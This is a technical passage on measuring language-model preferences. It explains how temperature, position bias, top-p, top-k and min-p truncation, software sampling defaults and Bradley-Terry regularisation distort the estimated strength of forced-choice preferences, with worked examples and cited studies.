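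A calculation from Buchanan and Foster's figures suggests that the limit can be loose. Qwen 3 (14B)'s index of 0.001 implies a position bias of about 7.6 in log-odds. In the earlier choice between portfolios returning 12% and 5%, the model's fitted utilities imply log-odds of about 3.6 in favour of the 12% portfolio. If the same position bias applies to this pair, the log-odds for the 12% portfolio are about 11.2 in the order that favours it and −4.0 in the other. Pooling the shares from both orders at $T = 1$ then gives 51/49, which looks like indifference, while the split without position bias is 97/3.

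It is uncertain whether the bias carries over. Buchanan and Foster say the models show it only when the portfolios are identical, which would make 51/49 too pessimistic. But they correct every pair for position, using a method that assumes the bias is the same in every pair.

Mazeika and colleagues get a better fit by averaging over both orders, but this does not settle what the letter means, since the proof above gives a reason to expect a better fit whatever it means. Averaging keeps the right winner in every pair, whereas a single order gives the wrong winner whenever the position bias favours the less preferred option and exceeds the preference.

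Varying the temperature can distinguish the two explanations. If a model is indifferent, its log-odds in the two orders are equal and opposite, and the pooled share is 50% at every temperature. If position bias is hiding a preference, the share moves away from 50% as the temperature rises, as the kayak's does between $T = 0.25$ and $T = 1$. But this test can also fail when the bias is strong. With log-odds of 12 and −10, the preference for the kayak is again 1, but its pooled share at $T = 1$ is 50.002%, which is too close to 50% to detect with any realistic number of samples. The token probabilities would reveal the preference with one query in each order.

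### Averaging log-odds instead of shares

The half-difference that Buchanan and Foster use to cancel position bias averages log-odds instead of shares. Let $\Delta u$ be the log-odds of the letter "A" over "B" in the original order, and $\Delta u^{\text{mirror}}$ the same quantity after the options swap places. The position-corrected log-odds are

$$\Delta z = \frac{1}{2}\left(\Delta u - \Delta u^{\text{mirror}}\right)$$

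In the kayak example, the log-odds of "A" are 3 when the kayak is Option A and 1 when the horse is. Half the difference is 1, which is the strength of the preference for the kayak. Subtracting removes the bias of 2 towards "A", which is the same in both numbers, but not the preference, which changes sign between them. The average of the log-odds of choosing the kayak, which are 3 and −1, gives the same result. Cai and colleagues point out that averaging the log-odds is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which here turns odds of about 20 to 1 and 0.37 to 1 into 2.7 to 1.

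Temperature divides the corrected log-odds by $T$, as it does in a one-token choice. The corrected split is 73/27 at $T = 1$ and 98/2 at $T = 0.25$, and multiplying the log-odds by $T$ gives 1 in both cases. The pooled shares, 61% and 51%, can't be corrected this way, because many combinations of preference and position bias could produce either one.

Pooling shares also makes the ratios of Bradley-Terry utility gaps depend on temperature, which they do not for one-token choices. Suppose three outcomes have utilities of 2, 1 and 0 in log-odds at $T = 1$, with a position bias of 2 in every comparison. The utility gap between the best and the worst is twice the gap between neighbours. The next table shows the log-odds a researcher would calculate from the pooled shares.

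| | Neighbouring outcomes | Best against worst | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without position bias, at any T | 1/T | 2/T | 2.0 |
| Pooled shares at T = 1 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 2.3 |
| Pooled shares at T = 0.5 | 0.23 | 1.10 | 4.7 |

No set of Bradley-Terry utilities can reproduce either row of pooled shares, because the two smaller gaps do not add up to the larger one. Cai and colleagues prove that the same is true for almost any set of scores when there is a position bias. They add that a Bradley-Terry model may still be a good approximation, especially if the bias is small. Indifference points are unaffected, because the pooled share is 50% only when $a + b = 0$.

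The correction extends to longer lists. In *AnyJev Technical Report*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) rotate the list until every option has appeared once in every position, then average each option's log probabilities across the rotations. This removes position bias completely if each logit is the sum of a term for the option and a term for its position.

They tested the method on eleven models, using two tasks with 20 options each. Before the correction, reversing the list changed the answer on about 33% of items in both tasks. After the correction, it changed 14% in one task and 18% in the other. It would have changed none if the logits were exact sums of a position term and a content term, so position and content must interact to some extent. With two options, the correction removed all order dependence, but it would do so even if the logits were not exact sums, because reversing a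 list of two produces the same pair of prompts.

Researchers with only sampled answers can't just average the log-odds, because an option chosen ten times out of ten has infinite log-odds. They can instead add a position term to the utility model. Cai and colleagues fit one for each judge, and Buchanan and Foster fit one for each of their proprietary models. Fitting the term requires answers that vary while the options stay in the same order, and sampling at low temperature removes that variation.

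### Text written before the answer

A model that writes a sentence before naming its choice draws every token of that sentence at the chosen temperature. As a calculation, suppose it begins with one of two openings. It writes opening 1 with probability 0.4 and then chooses A 95% of the time. It writes opening 2 with probability 0.6 and then chooses A 30% of the time. At $T = 1$, the total share of A is

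$$0.4 \times 0.95 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.56$$

At $T = 0.5$, the probability of opening 1 falls to 0.31. The model chooses A 99.7% of the time after opening 1 and 15.5% of the time after opening 2, so A's total share drops to 0.41. Greedy decoding always produces opening 2 and then B. Lowering the temperature has changed the winner from A to B, even though at every step it only made the more probable token more probable.

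Sun and Zhang (2026), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, studied a choice of this type. They told GPT-4o that it was visiting a store to buy baby diapers, described two brands and asked whether it would buy Pampers, Huggies or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents per diaper, while the price of Pampers ranged from 25 to 40 cents in one-cent steps. They ran each of the 16 prompts 1,000 times at $T = 1$ and let the model phrase its answer freely. The first token that settled the choice, which they call the pivot token, came on average about six tokens into the response.

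GPT-4o's choice varied with how its response opened. In the most common response patterns, "I would choose" followed by a brand in bold type ended with Pampers 58% of the time, compared with 89% for "I would choose to buy". The paper's counts cover all 16 prices, so part of the difference may arise because GPT-4o used the openings at different rates at different prices.

Sun and Zhang priced Pampers at 31 cents, where it was the more popular brand, and varied the temperature $T$ from 0 to 1.8. GPT-4o chose Pampers more often below $T = 1$ than at $T = 1$. Above $T = 1$, the brands' shares became more even, and beyond 1.8 the responses turned into nonsense. Both shifts are in the direction given by the one-token formula, and Pampers remained the leading brand. Sun and Zhang nevertheless warn that a temperature chosen to control randomness can bias the average response.

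They also recorded the probabilities at the pivot token, rescaled to add up to one across the three alternatives, and called the result "model belief". They used it mainly because it gives accurate estimates from fewer runs. At $T = 1$ without truncation, its average over many runs equals the choice share. This is because the rescaled probability of Pampers after any given opening equals the chance that the model names Pampers next, and averaging over all openings gives the overall chance.

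This average can change with temperature, even though the log-probabilities that OpenAI returns describe the distribution before temperature is applied. This is because temperature changes which openings the model writes, and the probabilities at the pivot token depend on the opening. In Sun and Zhang's test, the average stayed near its $T = 1$ value at lower temperatures. At higher temperatures it became more even, though less so than the choices did.

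In the invented example, the unscaled probability of A is always 0.95 after opening 1 and 0.3 after opening 2. Its average over runs still falls from 0.56 at $T = 1$ to 0.50 at $T = 0.5$ and 0.30 under greedy decoding, because opening 1 is rarer at the lower temperature and never occurs under greedy decoding. Reading the log-probabilities removes the effect of temperature on the answer token but not on the text before it. In the diaper study, that text seems to have mattered only moderately, since the variance of model belief between runs averaged 0.0046 (a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points).

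### Sharpening tokens and sharpening whole responses

It is tempting to read $T = 0.5$ as squaring the probability of each complete response and rescaling the results to add up to one. Temperature does this only for responses of a single token. For a longer response $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it gives

$$p_T(y) = \prod_t \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{1/T}}{Z_t(y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and $Z_t$ is the sum that makes the probabilities at that step add up to one. Sharpening whole responses gives

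$$q(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/T}}{Z}$$

with one sum, $Z$, for all possible responses. As *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows in a short proof, the two distributions agree only if the product of the $Z_t$ is the same for every response. In general it is not, because each $Z_t$ depends on the text already written.

The example with two openings has four complete responses, with probabilities of 0.38 and 0.02 for A and B after opening 1, and 0.18 and 0.42 after opening 2. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives A a share of 50%, compared with 41% when temperature acts on each token. It also raises the probability of opening 1 slightly, from 0.40 to 0.41, because the answer that follows opening 1 is so predictable. Token-by-token temperature lowers that probability to 0.31. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*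 (2026) proves that, in general, sharpening whole responses favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated, relative to token-by-token temperature.

The two methods can even produce different winners as the temperature approaches zero. If opening 1 had a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.40, the most probable complete response would be opening 1 followed by A, at 0.43. Greedy decoding would still produce opening 2 followed by B, which would have a probability of 0.39, because opening 2 is the more probable start. A temperature of zero therefore does not reliably return a model's most probable response. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) describes the same conflict for tokens that lead to likely or unlikely continuations.

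Sharpening whole responses would also bias the measure of preference, against choices that the model can justify in many different ways. The probability of such a choice is spread over many responses, so it loses out as a label with several spellings does. Ordinary temperature settings don't offer this sharpening, but *Power-SMC* (2026) approximates it by sampling tokens and reweighting the partial responses at each step. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) proves that whole-response sharpening and ordinary temperature are equivalent on the final token of a response, so they don't differ when the answer is a single token.

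### Restricting the answer to one word

If the model is asked for a one-word answer, there is no opening and the first token is the pivot. Sun and Zhang repeated the diaper study with one-word answers and kept everything else the same, including the 1,000 runs at each price. The share of runs choosing Pampers fell more sharply as its price rose, and was closer to 0% or 100% over more of the price range. Changing the answer format therefore changed the apparent strength of preference even though the temperature stayed the same.

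One possible explanation is that the model switches from Pampers to Huggies at different prices depending on how its free-form answer begins, and averaging over these openings would flatten the combined curve. Another is that GPT-4o weighs the options differently when it has to answer immediately. Sun and Zhang do not test these explanations or determine which format better matches human choices, but they advise against requiring one-word answers just for convenience. With one-word answers, temperature does not change the ranking in each prompt, as long as each label has one spelling, but the measured preference may differ from the one the model shows when it writes freely.

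## How top-p and top-k sampling remove minority answers

Temperature widens or narrows the gap between the probabilities of two answers, but both remain possible at any temperature above 0. Top-p and top-k truncation can make the less likely answer impossible, even when the model answers with a single token. Some widely used open-weight models have truncation on by default.

### Top-k, top-p and min-p

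Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018), in *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, used top-k sampling to write 150-word stories. At each step, they kept the 10 most likely words and drew one at random in proportion to their probabilities. They had found that beam search, which looks for highly probable text, produced common phrases and repetition. Sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes introduced a very unlikely word, and the model handled the rest of the story badly because it had seen no such mistakes in training.

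Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, blamed incoherent text on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens. Each has a low probability, but together they come up too often. A fixed $k$ deals with this tail poorly, because some contexts allow hundreds of reasonable next words and others only one or two. Their alternative, top-p sampling, adjusts the number of tokens to the shape of the distribution:

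1. Rank the tokens from most to least probable.
2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches $p$.
3. Discard all the remaining tokens.
4. Divide each surviving probability by the total of the survivors, then draw a token.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes a later rule, min-p, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest probability. This fraction, called the base value, is usually between 0.05 and 0.1. In one example, the prompt is a sentence about rainbows that ends "dispersion of". At $T = 3$, "light" has a probability of 34.4%, "sunlight" 8.1% and "water" 3.4%. A base value of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44%, so only "light" and "sunlight" remain, with rescaled probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

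### Why a minority answer is not an unreliable tail

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) explains why truncation improves text. A model can give some probability to tokens that could never come next in real text. The paper proves that discarding tokens below some probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero.

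This guarantee doesn't help in a forced choice, because the prompt lists both "A" and "B" as valid answers. The tail that truncation removes may be the minority answer, which is one of the two answers the researcher wants to measure.

If we also treat a 5% share for "B" as an error, and "A" as the model's real answer, then the choice of $p$ determines how large a share must be to count as a preference. The model's preferences give us no reason to choose 0.95 over 0.8.

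Truncation is useful for removing tokens other than the two labels. In the earlier example with logits of 2.0 and 0.6 and 100,000 other tokens, those other tokens together have 3% of the probability at $T = 1.5$. A top-p of 0.95 removes them all and keeps both answers. However, discarding invalid replies after sampling achieves the same result and doesn't risk removing a valid answer.

### The split at which the minority answer disappears

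Suppose "A" and "B" have all the probability between them, and the more likely one has a share of $m$. Top-p sampling adds up probabilities from the top, so if $m$ is at least $p$, it stops after one token. At $p = 0.9$, an 89/11 split survives unchanged and a 90/10 split becomes 100/0. (The documentation of SGLang, an open-source engine for running language models, describes a total that "exceeds" $p$, so an exact 90/10 might survive there.)

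With two options, $m$ is never below 0.5, so a top-p of 0.5 or less gives the same answers as greedy decoding at any temperature. *Mind the Gap*, the study of stated and revealed values, used a top-p of 0.01, so its temperature of 0 made no further difference in two-option choices.

If the software applies temperature first, truncation acts on the rescaled split. Let $x$ be the log-odds of the more likely answer at $T = 1$. The other answer disappears when $x/T$ is at least $\ln(p/(1-p))$, or

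$$x \ge T \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$, the threshold is 1.77, so every preference stronger than about 85/15 at $T = 1$ becomes unanimous. At $T = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$, the threshold is 0.97, which corresponds to a preference of about 73/27 at $T = 1$.

Near the threshold, a small difference in preference makes a large difference in the output split. At $T = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$, a 72/28 preference produces a 79/21 split, while a 73/27 preference produces 100/0. No single prompt can have an expected output split between 80/20 and 100/0 at this setting, although a small sample of answers can still fall in that range by chance.

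With min-p, the less likely answer disappears when its probability is below the base value $b$ times that of the more likely one. In log-odds, this happens when

$$x > T \ln\frac{1}{b}$$

At $T = 1$, a base value of 0.1 removes the minority answer when the odds against it exceed 10 to 1, a split of about 91/9. A base value of 0.05 removes it when the odds exceed 20 to 1, or about 95/5. Lowering the temperature to 0.7 moves these thresholds to about 83/17 and 89/11.

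### The order of the filters

These formulas are for engines that apply temperature before truncation. vLLM, another open-source engine, applies temperature first, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. Nguyen and colleagues also calculate the min-p cut-off after applying temperature.

If software truncated before applying temperature, the threshold for removing the minority answer would depend only on $p$. At $T = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$, it would be 80/20 instead of 73/27. At temperatures above 1, applying temperature first keeps the minority answer at more lopsided splits. With $T = 1.5$ and $p = 0.9$, both answers remain up to a split of about 96/4, but would remain only up to 90/10 if truncation came first.

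When a request uses both top-k and top-p, vLLM applies top-k first and then top-p to the remaining tokens. Suppose "A" has probability 0.78, "B" has 0.12, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.10. A top-p of 0.85 alone would keep "B", because the probability of "A" is below 0.85. If top-k first removes almost all the other tokens, the probability of "A" rises to nearly 0.87, and top-p then removes "B".

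### Other tokens, other spellings and longer menus

Top-k sampling with a $k$ of 2 or more usually doesn't change a two-option choice, since the two labels are normally the two most probable tokens. It can change the result if a label has more than one spelling. Suppose "A" has two spellings with probabilities of 0.31 and 0.29, and "B" has one with 0.40. Without truncation, the model picks "A" 60% of the time. Setting $k = 2$ removes the less likely spelling of "A", so the model picks "B" 56% of the time. This is unlikely at typical values of $k$, which run from 20 to 64.

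Tokens other than the answer labels can also change the split at which top-p removes the minority label. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster report that Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on such tokens, and that some models tend to begin with a formatting mark such as an asterisk. If a single asterisk token had the whole quarter, a top-p of 0.9 at $T = 1$ would keep "A" and the asterisk but remove "B" once the split between the labels reached about 87/13. If thousands of unlikely tokens shared the quarter, "A" could never reach 0.9 alone, so "B" would survive even at a 99/1 split. Min-p avoids this problem as long as one of the labels is the most probable token, because whether it keeps the other label then depends only on the ratio between their probabilities.

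Both rules are more likely to remove options from longer menus. Suppose a model chooses among five options with probabilities of 40%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. A top-p of 0.8 keeps the first three, which add up to 85%, and rescales them to 47%, 29% and 24%. The other two are never sampled, so the researcher can't tell that the model prefers the fourth to the fifth. Top-k with $k = 20$ keeps all five, but on a menu of 26 options labelled A to Z it removes at least six.

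### Why researchers can't restore a deleted answer

Researchers can undo the effect of a known temperature by multiplying the log-odds by $T$. This also works after truncation if truncation kept both answers, because it does not change the ratio between the probabilities of the tokens it keeps.

Preference strength can't be recovered from sampled answers when truncation removes one of the options. At $T = 0.7$ and $p = 0.8$, top-p sampling turns both a 75/25 preference and a 99.9/0.1 preference into 100/0. A researcher who sees this split can infer only that the log-odds are at least 0.97, and collecting more answers doesn't narrow this down. Temperature divides the log-odds of every pair by the same number, whereas truncation leaves weak preferences unchanged and makes all strong ones look equally strong. This also causes problems when fitting utilities.

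For this reason, Buchanan and Foster set top-p to 1 in all their portfolio experiments. They explain that truncation would break the full-vocabulary softmax that their random utility model assumes. In that model, the noise added to each logit can be arbitrarily large, so every option has some chance of being chosen. A finite logit gap never produces a probability of exactly zero, so no value of κ can fit an answer that truncation has removed. Truncation would also distort their completeness index, the share of probability on valid labels, by removing some of the invalid tokens it is meant to count.

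### Truncation in pooled splits

Pooling can hide the effect of truncation. In the earlier example, a model picked the kayak nine times out of ten in one order and seven times out of ten in the other, for a pooled split of 80/20. If those are its true probabilities at $T = 1$, sampling at $T = 0.7$ with a top-p of 0.8 turns the 90% into 100% and the 70% into 77%. The pooled split is then about 89/11, which doesn't look truncated.

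Truncation can also produce an exact tie. The earlier calculation for Qwen 3 (14B) gave log-odds of 11.2 for the 12% portfolio in one order and −4.0 in the other. Without truncation, the pooled split at $T = 1$ is 51/49. With a top-p of 0.8, the model always picks the 12% portfolio in the first order and never in the second, so the pooled split is exactly 50/50. Raising the temperature can reveal a preference hidden by position bias, but with this top-p the split would stay at 50/50 until the temperature reached about 2.9.

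When a study pools the two orders equally, truncation can turn a winner into a tie but can't make the other option win. This is because top-p treats the two labels alike, and increasing an option's log-odds never reduces its share. When a study pools three or more wordings, truncation can reverse the winner. Suppose a model chooses the kayak 91% of the time under one wording and 28% under each of two others. Without truncation, the horse wins with a mean share of 51%. A top-p of 0.9 raises the 91% to 100% and leaves the others unchanged, so the kayak wins with 52%.

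### Hidden defaults in open-weight software

Developers of open-weight models often publish a file of recommended sampling settings (generation_config.json) alongside the weights. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) recorded the settings that took effect when they specified none. They compared three small models in several programs, including Hugging Face's Transformers library and Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer. The last column of the table is a calculation that assumes the software applies temperature first and the two labels together have all the probability.

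| Model | Software | T | Top-p | Top-k | Split at T = 1 that becomes 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Transformers | 0.7 | 0.80 | 20 | 73/27 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | Transformers | 0.6 | 0.90 | 50 | 79/21 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) and Llama 3.2 (1B) | Ollama | 0.8 | 0.90 | 40 | 85/15 |
| Gemma 3 (1B) | Transformers or Ollama | 1.0 | 0.95 | 64 | 95/5 |
| All three | vLLM's own defaults | 1.0 | 1.00 | Off | None |

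Developers recommend similar settings for newer models. *GRACE* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, followed each developer's documentation and used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for Gemma 4. With its settings for Ministral 3 (0.7 and 0.95), a model that prefers one of two answers by more than about 89/11 would always give that answer.

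Masoudian and colleagues took the vLLM values in the last row of the table from the object that holds the settings in vLLM's Python code. vLLM's documentation lists the same values for that object, with min-p also off. But when researchers run vLLM as a server, it applies the developer's file by default, if there is one. The same engine can therefore sample the same model with or without truncation, depending on how a researcher calls it. Starting the server with the option "--generation-config vllm" makes it ignore the file.

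SGLang's *Sampling Parameters* describes a similar default. The engine takes temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p from the developer's file and uses its own values only for those the file omits. The option "--sampling-defaults openai" restores the engine's values, which do not truncate.

Setting the temperature does not switch truncation off. Modular's software, for instance, uses the researcher's value for a parameter if there is one, otherwise the value in the developer's file, and its own default if neither exists. A researcher who sets only $T = 1$ could therefore sample Qwen2.5 with a top-p of 0.8 without any sign of it in their own code. This would make every preference of 80/20 or stronger unanimous.

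Some published studies set only the temperature. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) sampled Llama 3.1 (8B) and OLMo2 (7B) at $T = 1$ and otherwise used the inference software's default settings. Those defaults may have truncated some answers, depending on the software and the model's file, so readers would need the actual top-p and top-k values to reproduce the sampling.

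In *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, France and Albinsson (2026) varied the temperature from 1.0 to 1.8 and left top-p at its default. They cite API documentation that recommends changing only one of the two, since changing both makes it harder to tell what caused a difference. This is sound advice if the default top-p is 1. If it is lower, raising the temperature flattens the split and can also bring back answers that top-p had removed. With a top-p of 0.9, a 95/5 preference would appear as 100/0 at $T = 1$ and $T = 1.2$, then as 89/11 at $T = 1.4$. Without truncation, the splits at those three temperatures would be 95/5, 92/8, and 89/11.

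Masoudian and colleagues also compared benchmark scores across five ways of running each model. With identical sampling settings, the variance in scores between programs was 0.00112. It rose only to 0.00118 when each program used its own sampling defaults with the same limit on response length, and to 0.00190 when the length limit varied too. Default truncation and temperature therefore seem to have had little effect on average scores. But most of these scores measure whether answers are correct. If truncation raises a model's accuracy on a question from 80% to 100%, its score on that question rises by only 20 points, while the log-odds of a correct answer rise from 1.39 to infinity.

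Some defaults include a repetition penalty, which reduces the logits of tokens that have already appeared. Masoudian and colleagues found a default penalty of 1.1 for Qwen2.5 in Transformers and for all three models in Ollama. In vLLM, the penalty covers the prompt as well as the response, so it applies to both labels in a forced choice. If both labels have positive logits, a penalty of 1.1 divides each logit by 1.1, which reduces the log-odds between the labels by 9%. Unlike truncation, a repetition penalty can therefore make a preference look weaker.

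### Reading the probabilities before truncation

By default, vLLM returns log-probabilities calculated from the original logits, before penalties, temperature and truncation. A researcher can therefore recover a 75/25 split even if every sampled answer is "A". vLLM also lets researchers request the log-probabilities of specific tokens, which is useful when a label is too unlikely to appear among the top few. The vLLM version matters because an earlier sampler returned values calculated after penalties and temperature.

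The log-probabilities of the answer labels can't reveal a minority answer if truncation removes the text that leads to it. Suppose a model uses one opening 92% of the time and then always chooses A, and uses another 8% of the time and then always chooses B. If the two openings differ at the first token, a top-p of 0.9 at $T = 1$ removes the second. Every run then uses the first opening, after which the probability of A is 100% and that of B is zero. To detect B, the researcher would have to check the probabilities of the opening tokens as well, or sample again without truncation.

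## Estimating preference strength from few or unanimous answers

Truncation makes answers unanimous once a preference is strong enough. Small samples can also produce unanimous answers by chance, and a low temperature makes this more likely. If a model picks one option 90% of the time at $T = 1$, ten answers to the same prompt all agree with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. At $T = 0.5$ the same preference produces a 98.8/1.2 split, and the probability that all ten agree rises to 88%. The table gives the calculated chance of ten identical one-token answers.

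| Split at T = 1 | Sampled at T = 0.5 | Sampled at T = 1 | Sampled at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60/40 | 2.5% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| 80/20 | 55% | 11% | 1.7% |
| 90/10 | 88% | 35% | 5.6% |
| 99/1 | 99.9% | 90% | 38% |

At $T = 0.5$, both a 90/10 and a 99/1 preference usually produce a 10/0 result, although the second is twice as strong in log-odds. Asking ten times in each order reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Without position bias, a 90/10 preference gives twenty identical answers 12% of the time at $T = 1$ and 78% of the time at $T = 0.5$.

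A 10/0 result sets only a lower limit on preference strength. An option with a 74% share wins ten times out of ten about 5% of the time, so a researcher can rule out smaller shares with 95% confidence. That limit applies at the sampling temperature, and the equivalent limit at $T = 1$ is 63% if the answers came from $T = 0.5$ and 89% if they came from $T = 2$.

Hundreds of answers sampled at a low temperature may give little information about preference strength. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for one destination airport at $T = 0.2$ all returned Chicago O'Hare. At $T = 1$, 300 requests returned two different airports. If the choice were between two airports with one-token names, 300 identical answers at $T = 0.2$ would be compatible with a 72/28 split at $T = 1$.

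The paper instead asks the model to state a probability distribution, which produced 35 destinations in a single call. But stated probabilities may not match choices. When Sun and Zhang asked GPT-4o how likely it was to buy Pampers, its average answer stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. When it had to choose, it picked Pampers almost always below 30 cents and about half the time at 34 cents.

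### Ford's condition and infinite utilities

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a Bradley-Terry model, finds the utilities that make the observed answers most probable. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. If the player's chance of winning each game is $p$, the probability of this record is $p^5$, which is highest at $p = 1$, and this requires an infinite gap between the two utilities.

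With more than two options, a unanimous pair need not make the estimated gap infinite, because other comparisons can limit it. Butler and Whelan (2000) restate the exact condition for all the estimates to be finite, which L. R. Ford published in 1957, in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*. For every way of splitting the options into two groups, each group must win at least one comparison against the other. Glickman notes that similar conditions apply to Thurstonian models.

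Suppose a language model compares a kayak, a horse and a parrot, with ten answers per pair. The kayak beats the horse 8/2, the horse beats the parrot 7/3, and the kayak beats the parrot 10/0. Ford's condition holds despite the unanimous result, because the kayak lost to the horse twice and the horse lost to the parrot three times. The fitted gaps are 1.76 between the kayak and the horse and 1.12 between the horse and the parrot, which add up to 2.88 between the kayak and the parrot. The fitted model therefore predicts a 95/5 split for the unanimous pair.

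Suppose the kayak also beats the horse 10/0. The kayak then has no losses, so raising its utility always improves the fit and no finite value is best. The gap between the horse and the parrot is still finite, at $\ln(7/3)$, or 0.85. Butler and Whelan recommend finding such divisions first, assigning a probability of 1 to wins across them, and then fitting utilities within each group.

Lower temperatures make this failure more common. Suppose the true splits at $T = 1$ are 80/20 for kayak against horse and 70/30 for horse against parrot, which implies about 90/10 for kayak against parrot. With ten answers per pair, the data violate Ford's condition about 5% of the time at $T = 1$ and 56% of the time at $T = 0.5$.

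*Utility Engineering* favours close comparisons, which makes unanimous results less likely, but the best of the 500 outcomes still has to lose at least once. Its Thurstonian model can also fit unanimous answers by shrinking the variances instead of widening the gaps between means. If every comparison were unanimous and agreed with one ranking, any means in that order would fit perfectly as the variances approached zero, so the distances between them would be arbitrary. The paper reports that its fitted means are more sensitive to the number of samples than to temperature.

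### Penalties and stopping rules

Researchers usually avoid infinite estimates by adding a penalty for large utilities, a practice called regularisation. A ridge penalty subtracts a multiple of the squared utilities from the log-likelihood $\ell$:

$$\ell(\theta) - \lambda \sum_j \theta_j^2$$

where $\theta_j$ is the utility of option $j$ and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *DSArena* (2026), which ranks AI data-science agents by human preferences, uses a ridge penalty partly to stabilise estimates for agents with one-sided records.

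Glickman describes two alternatives that add invented results to the data. One adds δ wins to each side of every pair. The other adds a "phantom player" with a fixed utility of 0 and gives every real option ρ wins and ρ losses against it. The table shows how these methods score two options after a 10/0 result.

| Method | Setting | Log-odds | Predicted split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge penalty | λ = 1 | 1.63 | 84/16 |
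| Ridge penalty | λ = 0.1 | 3.36 | 97/3 |
| Ridge penalty | λ = 0.01 | 5.25 | 99.5/0.5 |
| Added wins | δ = 1 | 2.40 | 92/8 |
| Added wins | δ = 0.5 | 3.04 | 95/5 |
| Added wins | δ = 1/98 | 6.89 | 99.9/0.1 |
| Phantom player | ρ = 1 | 2.76 | 94/6 |

Every row uses the same answers, so the differences in reported strength come entirely from the method and its setting. Glickman explains that a ridge penalty is equivalent to a Bayesian prior in which the utilities follow normal distributions centred on zero.

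Glickman suggests choosing δ by asking how likely a second win should be after one win and no losses. A probability of 75% gives a δ of 0.5, and 99% gives a δ of 1/98. Researchers can also use cross-validation, which picks the δ that best predicts answers left out of the fit, but Glickman warns that small or very one-sided datasets may not contain enough information for this.

Penalties can change predictions even when the ordinary estimates are finite. Glickman fitted a model to the 2,430 games of the 2025 Major League Baseball season. The predicted chance of the Milwaukee Brewers beating the Colorado Rockies was 80% without a penalty and 71% when the penalty was a phantom player tuned by cross-validation.

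In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), a language model judge made four choices for each prompt, and all four agreed on 73% to 79% of prompts. The study assigned those prompts log-odds of $\ln 9$, about 2.2, the same value given by adding half a win to each side of a 4/0 score. The paper acknowledges that this compresses the strongest preferences to a probability of about 0.9.

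A penalty also interferes with the correction for temperature. With δ = 0.5, a 10/0 result gives log-odds of 3.04 at any temperature. The correction multiplies this by $T$, which leaves 3.04 for answers sampled at $T = 1$ but gives 1.52 at $T = 0.5$. A 99/1 preference, whose true log-odds are 4.60, would usually give 10/0 at both temperatures and so appear half as strong at the lower one.

Without a penalty, the result may depend on when the fitting program stops. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025), which ranks research proposals from pairwise comparisons, uses a standard iterative algorithm that stops when no score changes by more than one part in 100 million, or after 10,000 rounds.

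Suppose this algorithm receives data in which a kayak beats both a horse and a parrot 10 to 0, and the horse and parrot split 5 to 5. If all scores start equal, the ratio of the kayak's score to each of the other two increases by exactly 3 every round. The kayak's lead in log-odds is 5.7 after 100 rounds and 10.3 after 10,000, and it would keep growing with more rounds. Butler and Whelan say that infinite or zero estimates are the usual reason such a program reaches its iteration limit. A warning that a fit did not converge may therefore mean that the strongest preferences have no finite estimate.

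### One choice per price in the diaper study

Sun and Zhang measured how much small samples distort an estimate. In the diaper study, they fitted a logit model to GPT-4o's answers at 13 of the 16 prices. They used all 1,000 runs per price as the benchmark, then repeatedly drew smaller samples and refitted the model. The table shows the average price coefficient across 1,000 of these smaller samples, using either the sampled choices or the probabilities at the token that determined the choice.

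| Runs per price | From sampled choices | From token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.754 | −0.468 |
| 2 | −0.846 | −0.466 |
| 3 | −0.549 | −0.465 |
| 100 | −0.464 | −0.463 |
| 1,000 | −0.463 | −0.463 |

Under the benchmark coefficient, each extra cent on the price of Pampers divides the odds of buying them by about 1.6. Under the average coefficient estimated from one choice per price, each extra cent divides the odds by more than 6,000.

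A likely reason is that a single set of 13 choices sometimes switches cleanly from Pampers to Huggies at one price. A steeper curve then always fits better, so no finite coefficient is best, just as no finite utility is best for an option that wins every comparison. The reported average would depend partly on where the fitting program stopped.

A second fit supports this explanation. When Sun and Zhang removed "neither" from the model, the average coefficient from one choice per price changed from −8.754 to −4.496. The coefficient from 1,000 runs stayed at −0.463.

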